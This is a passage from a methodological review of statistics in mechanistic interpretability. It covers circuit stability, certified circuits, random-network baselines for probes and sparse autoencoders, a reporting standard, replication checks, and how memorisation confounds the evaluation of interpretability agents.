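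That is still above the 20% limit in the preregistered plan, and it concerns the basic question of which part of the network performs the task. But the discovered circuits did better than random sets of edges of the same size. With the original form of the statement, the rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. These results all come from one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, including the criteria for failure.

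### When different circuits do the same job

Low overlap doesn't always mean that two circuits work differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces every output, as does one with only $B$. Their overlap is zero, and more input data will never favour either one.

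Changing the nodes directly is more informative. If a researcher forces $A$ to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still outputs $X$. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit containing both nodes passes both tests.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that involved continuing a sequence of tokens by copying an earlier occurrence, and they varied how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In the four larger models, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

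A test might find no difference because it is too weak. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected that difference. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

Many circuit evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the study, this inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

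Mahale's circuits don't seem to be interchangeable in this way. Two of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would give given their accuracies. But many of these circuits were tiny and performed near chance, so they could hardly share a working mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, and they tested whether accuracy carried over, which is easier than matching individual errors. Repeated runs of one good method may well find interchangeable circuits even if runs with widely different settings do not.

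### Guarantees against small changes in the data

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to replace measured stability with a mathematical guarantee. They make many copies of a dataset, delete each example from each copy with probability $p$, and use each copy to search for a circuit. They keep an edge in the final circuit only if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the circuits found.

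The guarantee follows from the deletions. If someone changes $r$ examples, all of them are deleted together in a share $p^r$ of the copies, and there the search gets the same input as before. The changes can therefore move an edge's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. An edge that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as

$$r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

In the image experiments, $p$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95, which covers one changed example. That change could lower the vote from 95% to 55% at worst.

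Anani and colleagues describe the circuit as provably unchanged, which is slightly too strong. For example, suppose an edge appears in every search unless one particular new image is present. Adding that image cuts the edge's vote from 100% to 60%, so the edge keeps its majority but no longer passes the 95% rule.

The filtering seems useful even without the guarantee. On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38–75% fewer edges. The researchers tuned $p$ and $\tau$ for each language task and reported the best configuration, so the reduction on a new task might be smaller.

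The guarantee doesn't cover a fresh dataset, which replaces every example rather than just one. Anani and colleagues reach a limit of 59 changes in some experiments, but by the formula this requires deleting more than 98.8% of the examples each time. The guarantee also assumes that the search method and its settings stay the same, so it doesn't cover the choices that Mahale varied.

*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the voting idea to threshold settings. It computes the edge scores once, prunes the graph under many combinations of thresholds, and keeps the edges that survive all of them. This takes little compute, but it covers only the thresholds. Nobody has offered a guarantee that covers texts, metrics and search methods together.

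### Networks that have learned nothing

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a huge number of tests without correcting for their number. The equivalent check in interpretability is to run a method on a network with random weights and see whether the method still finds something.

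The paper tries this with probing classifiers on BERT. The classifiers predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from 1,000 sentences, and did much better than guessing at every layer. But the trained model's score was not statistically distinguishable from the scores of 100 randomly initialised copies at any layer. A random network still tends to give different words different vectors, so a classifier can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews without BERT's training.

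Comparing trained layers with random ones can also support a finding. In Pythia-160M, a classifier that predicted the coordinates of places from their names explained about 45% of the variation using only the word vectors that enter the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. The difference between the two was clear by the end of the network. Training therefore added geographical information in the layers, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

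Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do worse on this test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. They had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE and graded the explanations by fuzzing, which tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when each token received fresh random noise in place of its usual vector. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the problem depends partly on size.

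Another measurement did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low because many features detected only one token, which also made them easy to explain.

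Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average explanation score is insufficient evidence that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. The choice of random network also matters, because versions of Pythia with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones resembled the trained model more than Pythia's actual starting weights did. A researcher who used only the starting weights would see a larger gap and might overestimate what training had contributed.

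Beating a random-network baseline shows that training mattered, but it doesn't show that a layer forms a separate stage or that one model was copied from another. Those claims need their own baselines, such as layers that change at a steady rate for the first and unrelated trained models for the second.

### A short reporting standard

These results, together with the failures of other measurements, support seven requirements:

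| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The corpus, the number and length of texts, the tokenizer, and whether there is a start-of-text token | Longer texts cut one direction's share of the variance in Pythia-160M from 88% to 33% |
| The spread over resamples of whole texts, and how often each selected edge or unit recurs | Méloux and colleagues found a mean overlap of 0.561 between circuits |
| The same measurement on a second kind of text | Medical probing classifiers fell from an AUROC of 0.775 to between 0.52 and 0.60 on another country's exam |
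| Results under other defensible settings, including the runs that failed | In Mahale's study, the metric affected agreement far more than the prompt seed did |
| A null baseline suited to the claim, with its exact construction | Heap and colleagues got similar scores from trained and random models |
| For circuits, the accuracy of exactly the edges named, on the original texts and on others | Bayat Makou and colleagues found that extra edges could add 85 points |
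| Which choices came before the researcher saw the final texts | The share of interpretable weights in Pythia-70M fell from 12% to 0.4% on fresh text |

For a simple average, this can fit in two sentences. To use invented numbers, a paper might state that a layer's per-token sparsity is 92.1%, with a standard error of 0.3 points over 400 Wikipedia articles of 512 tokens each. It could add that the figure is 88.4% on 400 Python files, and that other common thresholds give values between 85% and 95%. A reader could then tell that a one-point difference between two layers on Wikipedia might be real, but that a one-point difference between two papers probably means nothing.

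A claim about stages or a circuit takes more space to report, because the result is a list of boundaries or edges and has no single standard error. A table or data file can show how often each boundary or edge recurs.

### How others should repeat a measurement

Replication works best when it changes one thing at a time. The first step is to rerun the original code on the original texts, which checks for mistakes and missing details. The next is to use new texts from the same corpus to measure the sampling error, and then a different corpus to test how far the claim extends. Changing the settings or the model is worthwhile only after these steps. The repeat of the hallucination-neuron study changed the models, the labels and the number of neurons together, so its smaller effect was hard to explain.

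Whoever repeats a measurement also needs a rule for deciding whether two results agree. For estimates $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ from independent sets of texts, with standard errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, a simple check is

$$z=\frac{|\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2|}{\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2}}.$$

If a paper reports a sparsity of 92% with a standard error of 1.5 points, and a larger repeat finds 88% with a standard error of 0.5 points, then $z$ is 2.5 and the results probably differ. If the original standard error was 3 points, $z$ is only 1.3. An original study with very few texts has such a large standard error that it is almost impossible to contradict, and a repeat that agrees with it is weak support. The check covers only sampling error, so two teams with different settings could get a large $z$ without either having made a mistake.

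*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications, negative results and small corrections, which now tend to end up in chat servers and forum threads. Nobody has tested whether such a platform would attract enough contributors. Even without one, publishing the list of texts and the result for each would help, because other researchers could then compute any standard error they wanted.

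### Cost, exploratory work and arbitrary cutoffs

For many measurements, all this takes a manageable amount of computing, because researchers can save the results of running the model, which is the most demanding step. The gradient scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts take up about 130 megabytes at four bytes each, and a bootstrap only has to average those saved numbers again. Anani and colleagues used similar reuse to run 1,000 votes with about 2.4 times the computing of a single search.

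Random networks needn't take much compute either, since 20 of them can give a p-value below 0.05. They take more for SAEs, because each random network needs a new SAE, and for circuit searches that remove edges one by one and can't reuse scores. A full grid like Mahale's is unrealistic for most projects, but varying the metric and one or two other influential choices would be a reasonable compromise.

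Strict standards could also discourage exploratory work, in which researchers look through activations for ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes such work from its recommendations, and Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be "guides, not doctrines". To avoid this problem, researchers can explore freely on half the texts, write down the most interesting claim, and test it once on the other half. They can then label the first part as exploratory in the paper. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) develops uncertainty estimates that remain valid when researchers keep revising a hypothesis as results arrive.

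Researchers can still add analyses after preregistering a study. When planning the study, Mahale didn't anticipate how strongly circuit size would distort the results. The paper reports both the planned figure of 73.2% and the later breakdown by size, and readers can see which came first.

The complaint that thresholds are arbitrary is fair. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. With a threshold of 0.8, a circuit of 10 edges passes if one edge is replaced (0.82) but fails if two are (0.67), while a circuit of 1,000 edges can have about 110 replaced and still pass. There is no statistical reason why that amount of change should be right for every purpose. Someone who plans to edit a particular edge needs that edge to recur nearly every time, while someone who claims only that late layers matter can tolerate much more change. If researchers report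 the overlap and how often each edge recurs, readers can apply their own threshold. Fixing a threshold in advance at least stops researchers from choosing one that their result happens to pass.

### When agreement comes from memory

Researchers increasingly use language models to run interpretability experiments, and they often test these systems by checking whether they reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The system received the components of a known circuit, ran its own experiments, and described what each component did. Its descriptions matched the experts' fairly well across six published analyses.

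Then the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, and it listed the attention heads by number with their published roles. This knowledge hadn't been obvious from its earlier work, in which it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and made mistakes.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones to test how much the system relied on memory. Performance barely changed until the scrambled share exceeded about 70%, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the system used the evidence, since scrambling would not have affected pure recall. The steady performance before the fall is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been remembering the answer or finding a real pattern despite the noise.

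The published answers can also be wrong. Experts had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A system that disagreed with the label would score lower, even though its description may be better.

One safeguard would be to renumber the heads by shuffling them within a layer, along with their weights. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but a memorised list of head numbers would then point to the wrong heads. A system could still guess plausible roles from the task alone, as Claude sometimes could.

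Haklay and colleagues tried a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. For five of the tasks, they scored how well groups of heads fit this pattern on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groups clearly contain real structure, but their low scores make them a doubtful standard for judging replications by either humans or language models.
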